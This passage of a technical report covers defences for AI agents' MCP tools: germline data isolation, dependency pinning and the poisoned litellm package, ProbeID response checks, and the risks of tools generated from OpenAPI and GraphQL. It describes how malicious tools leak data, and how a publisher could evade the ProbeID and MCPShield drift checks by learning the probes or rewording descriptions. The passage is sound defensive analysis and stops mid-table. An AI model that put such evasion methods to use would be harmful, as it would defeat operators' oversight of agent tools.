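Aun and colleagues propose a defence called germline execution, which doesn't depend on recognising bad code. It limits the data each running copy of a tool is given, so that a copy able to contact a destination never holds data that the destination shouldn't receive.

Suppose an agent asks a tool to annotate a scanned invoice and also gives it a salary sheet for reference. The tool uses an outside text-recognition service at `ocr.example`. The operator has labelled the invoice "finance" and the salary sheet "HR". The service may see only finance data, while the agent may see both documents. The call then runs as follows:

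1. When the operator installs the tool, the system verifies its signature and starts a clean process, the germline. This process loads the tool's code but never receives any user data.
2. When the call arrives, a planning step groups the destinations by what they may see. It reads the labels but not the documents. Here, `ocr.example` is in one group and the agent, which receives the tool's result, is in another.
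3. The system makes a disposable copy of the clean process for the `ocr.example` group. This copy gets the invoice and the name of the salary sheet, but not the sheet's contents.
4. The copy has no network connection of its own. It hands its request to a trusted component called the broker, which sends it to `ocr.example`, keeps a record and returns the reply. The system then destroys the copy.
5. The system makes another copy for the agent's group, with both documents. The broker never delivers this copy's requests to `ocr.example`. If a request matches the one already sent, the broker returns the recorded reply. If it doesn't, the broker logs the mismatch and returns a placeholder.
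6. The agent receives this copy's result, which the system labels as containing both finance and HR data. The system then destroys this copy too.

Any hidden code still runs, but it can't send the salary data to `ocr.example`, because only the copy without that data can connect there. Both copies start from the clean process, so neither holds anything from earlier calls.

This protection is useful for change control because it carries over to the next release. An operator can limit what a harmful line of code in an update discloses without having to find that line. The publisher can declare a new destination, but the operator's policy still controls what data may go there.

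### Results and running costs

Aun and colleagues ran each of 51 attack cases three times under every defence, or 153 runs per defence. The ablation in the table is germline execution with one part removed. It still uses disposable copies but gives a single copy all the data for a call.

| Defence | Runs with a detected disclosure |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, with labels on the tool's results | 108 (70.6%) |
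| Labels, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| Labels and limits, with a new process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Ablation | 9 (5.9%) |
| Germline execution | 0 |

In six of the 114 runs with only a signature check, the agent itself passed on the protected data, so the tools were responsible for 108. The percentages depend on the attacks the researchers chose to write and don't show how often real tools leak. The zero means no marker turned up where it shouldn't have in these tests. But Aun and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, the requests a destination receives can't depend on the contents of documents it isn't cleared to see, whatever the tool's code does.

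Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which is 2 to 28 times faster than starting a new process for each call. Copies run one after another, so a call with three took 97 milliseconds, about the same as a new process. In the researchers' harmless test session, 31 of 33 calls needed only one copy, though calls at a company with more complicated access rules could need more.

The system also worked with four unmodified official MCP servers. Over 780 calls, the results were the same as without the protection, except for the time given by a clock tool. Tools that keep information in memory between calls are less convenient, because each copy starts clean and the developer has to store that information through the broker.

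The mismatch log can provide evidence against a particular release. The system can run the same signed code again with and without the salary sheet's contents to check whether those contents caused the mismatch. However, it logged only 12 mismatches during the attack runs. In most of the other runs, it prevented the leak without recording anything, so an operator could keep using a malicious tool without finding out. The system can suspend a tool that causes repeated mismatches, but each update starts with a clean record, so a dishonest publisher could lift a suspension by releasing a new version.

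### Labels, timing and harmful commands

The operator has to label the data and decide what each destination may see. If somebody mislabels the salary sheet as "finance", the system will let `ocr.example` receive it. The guarantee also depends on the operating system, the broker and the signature check working correctly.

The proof does not cover timing channels, in which a program reveals information by when it acts. Running the copies one at a time reduced one such channel from at least 37.9 bits per second to at most 0.61, but didn't eliminate it.

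Harmful commands to permitted destinations are out of scope too. A command to delete a record may contain no confidential data, so limiting data doesn't prevent it. The operator needs separate rules for what a tool may do.

The `postmark-mcp` attack would probably have got past germline execution for a similar reason. Postmark needs the contents of an email to deliver it, so the copy that contacts Postmark would hold the whole message, and the extra recipient is an instruction to a permitted service. A rule comparing the recipients in the outgoing request with those in the agent's call would have been more effective and taken fewer resources.

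Remote servers get weaker protection because the operator can't copy a process on somebody else's machine. The system can only limit what it sends to the server and treat every reply as if it contained everything the server was cleared to receive. In a test with an honest remote tool, treating replies this way blocked all three attempts to post a result publicly, while ordinary labels blocked one.

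An operator can use the basic idea without a research prototype. If the accounts agent never needs salary sheets, the operator can deny it access to them, so none of its tools can leak them. If a company needs the same tool for finance and HR, it can run two installations with different data and credentials.

### Sensitive data in the arguments

Germline execution also assumes that the arguments of a call are public, and protects only the documents supplied separately with labels. This matters for language models because if the model copies a salary into a free-text argument, every copy of the tool receives it.

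*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) measured how often models include details that a tool doesn't need. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, were given 20 everyday requests containing personal information. Depending on the model, 81% to 88% of the tool calls included unnecessary sensitive data. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's anxiety and panic attacks. Explicit privacy instructions lowered the rates to between 36% and 76%, but had almost no effect on Llama. Newer models may do better, and the requests made this mistake easy.

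ToolMinimize rewrites a call's arguments before the tool receives them. It can delete a field, make it less specific, shorten it or substitute a made-up value. For example, it reduces the full address of a cancer hospital to "New York, NY" in a request for a weather forecast. In tests on 307 calls, it cut exposure by 81% to 92% on Li and Xu's own measure, and the arguments remained usable for the task. But its standard detector found only about 43% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. An optional language-processing component raised this to about 74%.

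Rewriting the arguments wouldn't have helped much with `postmark-mcp`, because an email tool needs the whole message. Rewriting suits `lookup_invoice` much better, since that tool needs only an invoice number. If the publisher added the optional `context` field from the earlier example, ToolMinimize would remove the field whenever it detected sensitive data in it.

The publisher can weaken this protection by editing the schema. Unless a schema has special annotations, ToolMinimize treats optional fields as unnecessary and required ones as necessary. Making `context` required would therefore make the rewriter more likely to leave data in it. An operator who relies on this kind of rewriting should require re-approval when an optional field becomes required, even if the description and the list of fields stay the same.

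## Pinned tools that changed anyway

An operator who had pinned `postmark-mcp` to one of its harmless versions would not have received the line of code that copied emails to a stranger. But a version pin covers only one part of a running tool. In two studies from late 2026, researchers found tools that changed while their version pins stayed the same.

### Five layers under one tool

Suppose the accounts agent's host runs a Python edition of the invoice server, and its configuration asks for version 1.4.2. The answers that `lookup_invoice` gives depend on five layers:

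| Layer | What a pin would record | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Package version | The release number, 1.4.2 | The packages that the server depends on |
| Source commit | The exact revision of the server's source code | The packages that the server depends on |
| Dependency lock file | The version and digest of every dependency | Everything in the file, if the installer ignores it |
| Installed environment | The packages actually on the machine | Settings and files elsewhere on the machine |
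| Remote service | Usually nothing, because somebody else runs it | The service's code and data |

Pinning a tool to a source commit is stricter than pinning it to a label such as "latest". Docker pins each local server in its MCP catalogue to one commit in Git, the standard system for tracking source code, because a branch name or "latest" would build whatever code was there at the time. Git tags, which publishers often use to mark releases, have a similar weakness because people can rewrite them. For that reason, the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python packages, recommends commits over tags.

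A lock file lists every package that a program needs, including the dependencies of its dependencies. PyPI warns that the file isn't secure unless it contains digests of the packages. The common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so its output isn't a lock file.

These lower layers matter because a dependency runs with the same access as the server that loads it. In March 2026, attackers uploaded malicious versions of litellm, a popular Python package. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes how one reached a developer's laptop. Cursor automatically started a local MCP server, and the server's launcher fetched the newest litellm, which the attackers had uploaded minutes earlier. They didn't have to trick the model or change the server's own code. The developer noticed only because a bug in the malware filled the machine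 with about 11,000 processes.

The bad versions of litellm were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and people downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates from the package's usual traffic that 40% to 50% of installations had no pin and took the newest version. The estimate is rough because it assumes that traffic that day was normal.

### One release with 15 sets of dependencies

The developer's server had no pin on litellm. In November 2026, James Lagermann of the security company Corelight reported a less obvious case, in which an administrator's workstation ran one fixed release of an MCP server. According to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, that release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, though nobody had edited its configuration. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography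 library, the library that handles login tokens and the MCP software development kit.

The coding assistants on the workstation relied on a launcher called `uvx`. Given one line of configuration, it fetches a Python package and runs it. Every entry named an exact release, version or commit. For the invoice server, the line might be `uvx invoice-server@1.4.2`, and the launcher would work roughly like this:

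1. It downloads version 1.4.2 of `invoice-server`.
2. It reads the dependencies that the package declares. Publishers usually declare ranges, such as any version of a cryptography library from 42 upwards.
3. It picks a version from each range, normally the newest, and installs everything in a new environment.
4. At later starts, it reuses that environment. If the environment has gone, it builds another and picks the versions again.

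The `uvx` documentation describes these environments as disposable and says the launcher keeps them only to make repeated starts faster. The launcher also runs each tool in isolation from any project. In Corelight's case, the community server's project had a lock file with digests, but the file had no effect because the launcher treated the server as a package to install and used its declared version ranges.

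*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) describes a similar limit in npm, the JavaScript package registry. A lock file there applies only to the application at the top of the dependency tree, so a package can't pass its locked versions on to the people who install it. A publisher can therefore test a server with one set of packages while its users run another.

Most starts on the workstation reused an existing environment. An assistant started one server 162 times in a week, while the launcher's cache held 19 builds of the same release and commit, about one for every two days. That is often enough to risk installing a poisoned package that is online for only a few hours. The workstation's MCP servers also had unusually valuable access. In one week they connected over 1,600 times to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

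Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or whenever someone installed the server or built an image of it. A server that fetches packages at launch can change between two conversations, whereas an operator who keeps using one image has the same environment until the next build. Help Net Security doesn't report how many of the 23 fetch packages at every launch. The 35 servers were not a random sample, so the two-thirds figure may not hold for MCP servers in general.

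### The price of a frozen server

Corelight also tested a remedy on five servers. The team pinned each one to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with digests, turned off its update checks and launched the installed program directly instead of through `uvx`. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the five servers 457 times. Each server's list of installed packages always matched the one from installation day.

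This result is unsurprising because nothing in the new arrangement installs packages. It is still useful to operators because it shows that ordinary use doesn't require a launcher that keeps rebuilding. But package lists can't show whether the servers' answers stayed the same.

Freezing a server can leave it with outdated packages. When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions `uvx` would have installed that day, and some of the 40 were important for security. The team had only just frozen the server, so the lock file must already have been out of date. An older package isn't necessarily vulnerable, but the gap will grow unless somebody updates the file.

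An extreme case is a server that nobody maintains, because an operator who pins it could keep its flaws indefinitely. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that the security company Glow found four serious flaws in reference servers that their maintainers archived in May 2025. The worst flaw, in a server for controlling a web browser, let an attacker run any command on the user's machine. The maintainers replied that no fix would come from that repository. Glow counted more than 17.3 million downloads of deprecated packages since July 2025.

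Pinning only some dependencies can be worse than pinning all of them or none. In a simulated year of updates for a large sample of npm projects, He and colleagues compared projects that pinned their direct dependencies with projects that accepted new versions. As expected, pinning left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. For projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, it also increased exposure to malicious updates, which they attribute to the way npm chooses versions. About 26% of the GitHub projects in their data were that large.

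The title *Pinning Is Futile* is stronger than this result supports, because the simulation pinned only direct dependencies, while a lock file that the installer obeys covers the whole tree. The paper's other simulation supports wider use of locked versions. If 100 carefully chosen packages pinned their dependencies, malicious updates would spread nearly 30% less on average. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their entire locked tree on to users. For MCP, this suggests that publishers should ship servers in a form that installs the locked versions, so that operators don't each have to rebuild Corelight's arrangement.

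Operators still have to decide when to update. PyPI suggests waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing a newly published package. PyPI quarantined the malicious litellm package within three hours and the malicious telnyx package within four, so a three-day wait would have avoided both. But the same wait delays urgent security fixes, so Dependabot and Renovate, two popular update tools, skip the wait for security updates by default.

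Lagermann recommends following the maintainers' advice on updates. For the MCP servers that Lagermann maintains, a nightly review checks for known vulnerabilities, and any fix goes out the next morning with a change log. This is a good routine for published flaws, but it wouldn't have found Glow's four, which aren't in the public vulnerability list that scanners use. An operator should therefore also check whether anyone still maintains a server, and replace it if nobody does.

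Each new lock file needs review as a change in its own right. He et al. point out that generating one picks up new versions wherever the declared ranges allow, so a fix for one library may arrive with twenty unrelated updates. A reviewer can compare the old and new files line by line and hold back the updates that the fix doesn't need.

Locked versions can also disappear. In *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025), a developer describes locking a version at 9:30 and its publisher deleting it at 10:00, after which anyone who installs from that lock file gets an error. The developer adds that the error is sometimes helpful, presumably because publishers often withdraw a version for a good reason. The operator of a production agent can avoid the error by keeping its own copies of the locked packages, but then needs another way to learn about withdrawals.

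FutureSearch moved its server off users' machines and now runs one audited version itself, so a poisoned dependency can't reach a user's files. A remote server gives the operator of the accounts agent the same protection, but the supplier then controls all five layers. The operator can't inspect the supplier's lock file or tell when the supplier rebuilds its environment.

### Seven changed tools in eleven weeks

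If an operator can't pin a layer, it can only test the tool to see whether its answers have changed. Chen and colleagues did this in their eleven-week study of 59 published tools, whose servers they had installed at exact versions. They recorded each tool's responses at the start and then sent identical inputs eleven more times. Some tools' responses vary from one call to the next, so they counted a change only if it exceeded the variation they had seen at the start. Scores for the size of a change run from 0, for identical responses, to 1.

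The seven tools changed for two kinds of reason. Three changed after the researchers reinstalled four servers at the same versions. The servers' software development kit accepts either of two major versions of a validation library, and the wording of the tools' error messages changed after the reinstallation. Corelight found the same mechanism; here it had a visible effect on responses. Chen and colleagues hadn't recorded the installed packages at the start, so they can't say which version of the library the new one replaced. A package list like Corelight's would have shown this.

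The other four tools changed because of the services behind them. Three reported the weather, so their answers should change. The fourth recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its difference score rose from 0.10 after one day to 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 by day 55, although the program's version stayed the same and two other tools on the same server gave constant answers. The researchers traced the change to the documentation service but couldn't identify a cause.

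They found no evidence of malice in any of the seven, and the new error messages would rarely matter to an agent. The documentation tool is more instructive because an operator could have pinned every package on the machine and still received different recommendations.

The researchers excluded an eighth tool, which lists the folders that a file server may open. Its answer changed because someone had renamed a folder on the test machine. An operator who watched only the server's packages would have missed this change too.

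### Accepting a tool or abstaining

The census belongs to a larger project called ProbeID, a method for deciding at the time of use whether a tool still behaves like the one the operator approved. It works in five steps:

1. When the operator approves a tool, the software generates up to 512 test inputs, called probes, that fit the tool's input schema. It stores them with the tool's responses as a trusted reference.
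2. Before a later use, it secretly draws a random sample of the stored probes and sends them to the tool. If several tools claim to be the approved one, it sends the same sample to each of them.
3. It removes details that ought to vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the fields in a standard order.
4. It scores the difference between each new response and the stored one from 0 to 1, and averages the scores for each candidate.
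5. It accepts the closest candidate if that candidate's average is low enough and clearly lower than the next one's. Otherwise it abstains, and the host can ask a person.

If there is only one candidate, such as the accounts agent's single invoice server, only the check for a low enough average applies.

Chen and colleagues' standard score depends on how much of a response differs. If a changed version of `lookup_invoice` gets one of its four fields wrong, such as the amount, the response scores 0.25. Exact comparison, a simpler alternative, scores any difference as 1.

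ProbeID can distinguish between tools that have identical definitions. One test mixed each genuine tool with eight impostors that had the same description but returned altered data. ProbeID picked the genuine tool in 95.6% of cases, while methods that used only descriptions did no better than guessing. In every miss, an impostor had matched the genuine tool on all the available probes.

The invoice server also shows why the third step is difficult. An invoice that was unpaid in January may be paid by June, so even a tool that works correctly would give a different answer. The operator could leave the payment status out of the comparison, but a harmful change to that field would then go unnoticed. Old, settled invoices would make better probes.

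### How many probes are enough

Chen and colleagues prove that choosing the closest candidate gives a correct tool with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of probes satisfies

`m > (2/γ²) · ln(2(n + k)/δ)`

The symbols have these meanings:

- **m** is the number of probes, each of which goes to every candidate.
- **γ** (gamma) is the margin. It is the smallest gap between the expected score of any wrong candidate and that of the genuine tool.
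- **n** is the number of tools in the registry, and **k** is the largest number of impostors that might join them, so n + k is the most candidates there can be.
- **δ** (delta) is the accepted probability of a wrong choice.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If m independent scores all lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average differs from the true value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With n + k candidates, the chance that at least one average is off by that much is at most 2(n + k)e^(−2mε²). If every average is within γ/2 of its true value, the genuine tool must have the lowest one. Setting ε = γ/2 and requiring the total chance of a miss to be below δ gives the bound.

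With a margin γ of 0.5, nine candidates and an accepted error of 5%, the check needs 48 probes, since (2/γ²) × ln(2 × 9/0.05) = 8 × ln 360 ≈ 47.1. Each probe goes to all nine candidates, which makes 432 calls. With exact comparison, the margin would be 0.5 if the genuine tool always repeated its answers and the impostors were wrong on half of all inputs.

The margin has far more effect than the number of candidates:

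| Margin γ | Probes with one candidate | Probes with nine candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 48 |
| 0.25 | 119 | 189 |
| 0.1 | 738 | 1,178 |

The figures for one candidate come from a related result in the paper, which covers a tool that may have replaced the genuine one. These figures are more useful to an operator with a single invoice server.

With nine candidates, the bound of 48 probes applies to a rule that always chooses one. If ProbeID is allowed to abstain, 48 probes still limit the chance of a wrong choice to 5%, but it may abstain often. Guaranteeing an answer at the same confidence level takes about four times as many probes, or 189, and requires that no impostor behave exactly like the genuine tool.

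The theorem assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates, that the software draws the probes at random, and that one response does not affect the next, which rules out tools that remember earlier calls. It also assumes that the margin γ is above zero on the probes in use. An operator can't know in advance how a future version will differ, so in practice γ is the smallest change the operator wants to be sure of catching. A server that gives wrong answers to one request in a thousand will probably pass.

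The probes also need to stay secret, because a publisher who knows them can have the server answer those correctly and change everything else. Researchers can keep the stored answers private, but every check sends the questions to the server, so a publisher who records incoming calls could eventually recognise them. Chen and colleagues don't claim protection against an attacker who learns the probes this way.

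### Changed tools in an agent's work

Chen and colleagues also tested the method with an agent that used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The agent did 16 tasks with tools for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. In some runs, the researchers replaced the genuine servers with altered ones that had the same names and definitions. They repeated each of the agent's calls on the genuine servers to find wrong answers, and classed a task as tainted if the agent had received at least one wrong value.

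| With altered servers | Wrong answers among calls they could check | Tainted tasks | Refused calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 93 of 1,476 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| ProbeID with all stored probes | 20 of 1,159 | 9 of 16 | 102 |

The check refused nothing when the servers were genuine. The numbers of tainted tasks were the same in all three repetitions, but 16 tasks on four servers are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. Chen and colleagues' 95% interval for it runs from 12.5 to 62.5 percentage points.

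The benchmark's task success score was perfect with and without the altered servers, so an operator who monitored only whether the agent finished its work would have seen no problem. The score also can't show whether an agent found the right answer another way after ProbeID refused a call.

All 20 remaining wrong answers came from two tools, which passed the check every time. One calculates the determinant of a stored matrix. The automatically generated probes named matrices that nobody had created, so the genuine and altered tools gave the same error. The other converts several units in one call. ProbeID's generator could produce only seven different probes for this tool's complicated schema, and none of them used a conversion that had changed. In both cases the measured difference was zero, so more probes of the same kind would not have helped.

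An invoice lookup could easily fail in the same way. A generator given only the type of `invoice_id`, a string, will produce made-up numbers, and every version of the tool will return an error that no such invoice exists. In the census, ten of the 35 tools with perfectly repeatable answers had returned an error to every probe. Somebody who knows the tool should add probes with real invoice numbers and, for the matrix tool, a probe sequence that creates a matrix first.

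The checks also needed many calls, about 500 for each decision plus another 76,174 to record the trusted answers for the four servers. In a single run, exact comparison with 32 probes made 8,412 test calls instead of 126,428 and left 8 tainted tasks. Exact comparison suits calculators, which always give the same answer to the same input. A tool whose answers vary for the same input would need the more gradual score or a statistical comparison.

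When the researchers later applied exact comparison with at most 32 probes to the census, it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had only one recorded probe, which is too few for any difference to cross the threshold, and the fourth was too noisy. ProbeID therefore looks useful for tools with plenty of good probes and stable answers, but an operator shouldn't assume it covers the rest.

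A refusal also doesn't mean that a tool has become malicious. A legitimate bug fix can change the answers too, and the operator has to record a new reference after approving it. The check is therefore a good trigger for re-approval, particularly for remote servers, where a digest of the tool's definition can't reveal new code. But if a tool was already compromised when ProbeID recorded its answers, ProbeID will keep accepting it.

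### Leaks that leave the answers alone

ProbeID compares only what a tool returns. If the invoice server starts reading from a test database, its answers for settled invoices will change and the check can detect it. But if the server sends a copy of every invoice to a second address and still returns the right amounts, every probe will match. ProbeID would also have missed the line in `postmark-mcp` that copied emails, unless that line had changed the tool's response too. To catch or contain such leaks, an operator has to inspect network traffic or limit what data the tool gets.

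*MCPShield* (2026) describes a defence that can use more evidence. A language model receives a summary of a tool's earlier and recent activity, including execution traces, and rates the drift from 1 to 5. Under its instructions, a change alone isn't malicious, and high ratings are only for behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. If the rating is above a set threshold, the host may reject the server.

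This should produce fewer refusals after honest updates, and it can detect a leak if the traces include the connection to the second address. But the result depends on a model's judgement and has no bound like ProbeID's. A publisher could also evade the check by adding "also archives invoices with our partner" to the description in the same release as the copying code, because the behaviour would then match the description. The host should therefore compare behaviour with the description that the operator approved, not with the latest one.

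### Tools that are unsafe to call as a test

Sending 48 probes to `lookup_invoice` does little harm, but sending them to `pay_invoice` could make 48 payments. Chen and colleagues limited the census to tools that only read data, and kept their own list of which tools were safe to call. An operator needs such a list too, and can't base it on `readOnlyHint` because that is only the publisher's claim.

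An unaltered tool can also fail to match its own recorded answers if calling it changes its state. The researchers built a counter that added one at each call and returned the total. When they tested it on a running server, the total had increased since the answers were recorded, so even the genuine counter no longer matched them, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When they instead started a fresh copy for each set of probes, the genuine counter matched its record, and ProbeID distinguished it every time from an altered one that added two.

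The same approach worked for a data store whose altered version ignored attempts to overwrite a value, and for a tool whose altered version stopped checking passwords. Chen and colleagues recommend testing such tools in a sandbox that resets, or in a dry-run mode that performs no real action, and abstaining if neither exists. They wrote these tools themselves, and the altered versions did not check whether they were being tested.

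For `pay_invoice`, the supplier might offer a test system with imaginary bank accounts, where the operator could check that the tool pays the right amount once and rejects an invoice that has already been paid. If the tool runs on a local server, the operator can run the same installed code in the test and in production. A remote supplier's test system may run different code from its live one, so a good result is weaker evidence that the live tool works correctly.

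If there is no test system, the operator can check real payments. After each call, separate software could compare the recipient and amount in the bank's records with the invoice and the agent's request. This would catch a changed tool only after its first wrong payment, so the operator should also set a low payment limit for the first days after any update.

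## Tools generated from an API description

Most MCP tools are thin wrappers around a web API, an interface through which programs use an online service. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) examined 114 official MCP servers and found that 101 relied wholly or partly on an API the supplier already had. Of the 87 that relied on it entirely, 80 added almost nothing. If the supplier describes its API in a machine-readable file, an ordinary program can generate the tool definitions and the code behind them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Google ADK, Semantic Kernel and LangChain among the frameworks that do this at runtime. The generated description of `lookup_invoice` may therefore be a sentence that a developer wrote for other programmers, not for an agent.

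### From the API file to `lookup_invoice`

OpenAPI is a widely used format for such files. The invoice supplier's file might contain this:

```yaml
servers:
  - url: https://api.invoices.example.com
paths:
  /invoices/{invoice_id}:
    get:
      operationId: lookup_invoice
      description: Returns the supplier, amount, due date and payment status of one invoice.
      parameters:
        - name: invoice_id
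          in: path
          required: true
          description: Invoice number, e.g. INV-20417
          schema: { type: string }
      security:
        - bearerAuth: []
```

Mastouri and colleagues built a generator that makes one tool from each operation, meaning each pairing of a path with a method such as GET (read) or DELETE. It works in five steps:

1. It reads the file and takes the API's address from the first entry under `servers`.
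2. It replaces every reference in the file with the text referred to, and repairs common faults such as duplicate operation names.
3. It reads the login rules and prepares a settings file where the operator fills in the credentials.
4. For each operation, it writes a function that sends the request, derives the input schema from the parameters, and registers the two as a tool.
5. It saves the result as a server that is ready to run.

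Anyone who can edit the API file can change the tool, but only some edits appear in its definition:

| Part of the API file | What it controls | Appears in the tool definition |
|---|---|---|
| `operationId` | The tool's name | Yes |
| `description` | The tool's description | Yes |
| `parameters` | The input schema, including its prose | Yes |
| Method and path | The request the tool sends | Not usually |
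| `servers` | The machine that receives the request | No |
| `security` | The credentials the tool attaches | No |
| A new operation | A new tool | Yes, as a new entry |

The `servers` line deserves the closest review. A new address there would send every invoice request, along with the operator's access token, to a different machine. This change would alter a digest of the API file but not a pinned digest of the tool definition.

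The generated tools also depend on the generator's rules. FastMCP, a popular library for building MCP servers, names a tool after its `operationId`, or its summary if there is no `operationId`, or its method and path if there is neither. Deleting an `operationId` that looks unused therefore renames the tool. mcp-use, another generator, ignores parameters sent as cookies and adds a suffix when two inputs have the same name, so switching generators can change the tools even if the API file stays the same.

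By default, FastMCP also turns every endpoint in the file into a tool. If the supplier's developers add a payments endpoint for their own website, the next run could give the accounts agent a payment tool that nobody decided to offer it.

### How often the generated tools work

Mastouri and colleagues ran their generator on the API files of 77 services and tested 2,190 of the resulting tools, of which 1,666 (76%) worked. The failures were concentrated in 18 services. In most of those, nearly every sampled tool failed, usually because the API file described the login rules wrongly or gave an unusable address. For example, none of the 81 sampled GitHub tools or the 151 sampled Stripe tools worked.

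A repair program raised the success rate to 94.2% and got all the sampled GitHub and Stripe tools working. It uses fixed rules to find mismatches between the API file and the supplier's published documentation, then uses GPT-4.1 to write a correction. Three of the 19 corrections for genuine faults were wrong. In two of them, the model couldn't find the real address and filled in `https://api.example.com`.

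That placeholder is harmless, but a plausible wrong address could have received the operator's credentials. The repair step also means the process no longer runs entirely on fixed rules. An operator can deal with both problems by running the repair once, reviewing the changes it records, and storing the corrected file as the generator's input from then on.

These success rates show only that the tools ran. The researchers told the model which tool to call each time, so the tests didn't measure how well it would choose among them. FastMCP's makers say models do significantly better with servers designed by people than with automatically converted ones, and they recommend conversion mainly for prototypes. One likely reason is the number of tools. Converting everything gave a median of 73 tools per service. Developers who build a server by hand expose a median of 19% of the API's operations,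 and they mostly leave out those for logins, permissions and settings.

Mastouri and colleagues cut this to 49 by filtering out sensitive or outdated categories and merging related operations. Both steps create new ways for an edit to change the tools. GPT-4.1 assigns some categories based on tags in the API file, and the filter keeps an operation if any of its categories is acceptable, so an extra tag could bring back a tool the filter had removed. The merging step combines an operation that lists items with one that fetches a single item. If the supplier added an operation that lists all invoices, the generator would merge it with `lookup_invoice`, and a call without an invoice number would then return the whole list.

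An explicit list of permitted operations would be safer for an agent in production. New operations would stay out until somebody added them.

### When a summary became code

A flaw in the generator can also make a normally harmless edit dangerous. NVD's *CVE-2026-22785 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, concerns orval, a program that generates code from OpenAPI files. Orval copied each operation's summary into the MCP servers it generated without proper checks, so text in the API file could run as code. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Eight days later, GCVE's *CVE-2026-23947* (2026) described a similar flaw in orval that the first fix had missed, involving a different description field.

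Someone who read orval's output could have found the unwanted code, but reading the output doesn't reveal every generator flaw. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32871*, a flaw in FastMCP's converter let a tool call use the server's credentials to reach parts of the API outside the intended endpoint. This happened only when a call contained certain values, so the generated definitions would have looked normal. The makers of both programs have released fixes, but operators with generated servers should treat a new version of the generator as a change to every tool it makes.

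### Live edits in Apollo MCP Server

Apollo GraphQL's MCP server generates tools from GraphQL, a language in which the caller of an API names exactly the data it wants. A developer writes a query in advance, and the server makes a tool from it. For the accounts agent, the query might be:

```graphql
# Returns the supplier, amount, due date and payment status of one invoice.
query lookup_invoice($invoice_id: ID!) {
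  invoice(id: $invoice_id) { supplier amount dueDate status }
}
```

According to Apollo GraphQL's *Define MCP Tools*, Apollo's server takes a tool's name from a stored GraphQL query, its input schema from the query's variables and its description from the query's comment. When the model calls the tool, the server looks up the query by name and sends it to the API with the model's values. Rewriting the comment can't change the query, so Apollo separates a tool's wording from its behaviour more than most servers do.

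If a query has no description, the server composes one from the API's schema, so anyone who edits the schema's documentation also changes the tool's description. An operator can override this description in the server's configuration, but the override doesn't change the text attached to each argument. It also stops applying, without warning, if somebody renames the query.

The server picks up edits to its queries without a restart. If the queries are in a collection on GraphOS, Apollo's hosted platform, a change can take up to 60 seconds to appear. Schema updates can also change a tool while the server is running. According to Apollo GraphQL's *Limitations*, the server doesn't scan definitions for hidden instructions, compare the live tool list with an approved copy, or require approval before an update takes effect. The documentation tells operators to treat all these sources as trusted.

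Honest mistakes can spread just as quickly. If a developer tests the query in Apollo's editor and saves it to the collection with `INV-20417` still filled in, every later call will look up that invoice, whatever the employee asked for. If an update takes the collection past 100 queries, the server applies it and then stops checking for more, so a later correction might not reach the server.

In *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10*, Apollo's assessment of its own product, Lawrence (2026) says of live reloading, "The trust boundary moved. It didn't close." Anyone who can edit the collection can change what the agent does, so edit permission should be as hard to get as permission to release code.

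Apollo GraphQL's *Apollo MCP Server Security Audit* (2026) recommends naming everyone who can edit each source and, after every change, comparing the live definitions with the last approved copy before agents receive them. That comparison is difficult to make in time if agents can receive an edit within a minute. An operator could make the edit in a test collection first, or ship the queries and the schema as read-only local files with each release. The second option gives up live reloading, which is probably a good trade for an agent that handles invoices.

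### A new query on every call

Apollo's server has an optional tool called `execute` that lets the model write its own query each time. The tool's definition can stay the same for years while what it can do expands. If the supplier adds a `bankDetails` field to its invoices, an agent using the stored `lookup_invoice` query won't receive that field until somebody edits the query. With `execute`, the model can request it the same day.

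Pinning the definition of `execute` therefore gives the operator very little. OpenAI's directory forbids a similar kind of general-purpose tool because reviewers can't see what it will do. Apollo does let operators limit operations that change data. By default, the server allows none. A second setting allows only those that developers have stored in advance, and a third lets `execute` run any operation that changes data.

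According to the documentation, the server checks only the syntax and type of each `execute` query, and the API behind it has to make any other checks. This contradicts Lawrence, who says the server checks each query against the schema before running it. An operator who enables `execute` should therefore set the limits in the API, by giving the agent an account that can't read bank details.

### One call through ten checks

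A host could instead compare each call with what the operator approved. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a program that does this for tools made from OpenAPI files. For each tool, the operator writes a contract that specifies the tool's permitted versions, required scopes, input schema and level of side effects, and the digest of the approved API file. At startup, the program recomputes the file's digest and records whether it matches.

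Each call then goes through ten checks, with four possible outcomes: allow, warn, review or block. Suppose an update has added the optional `context` field to `lookup_invoice`, and the model fills it in. The host has also labelled the call "internal" for audit purposes, although the contract requires "sensitive".

| Check | Approved contract | This call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
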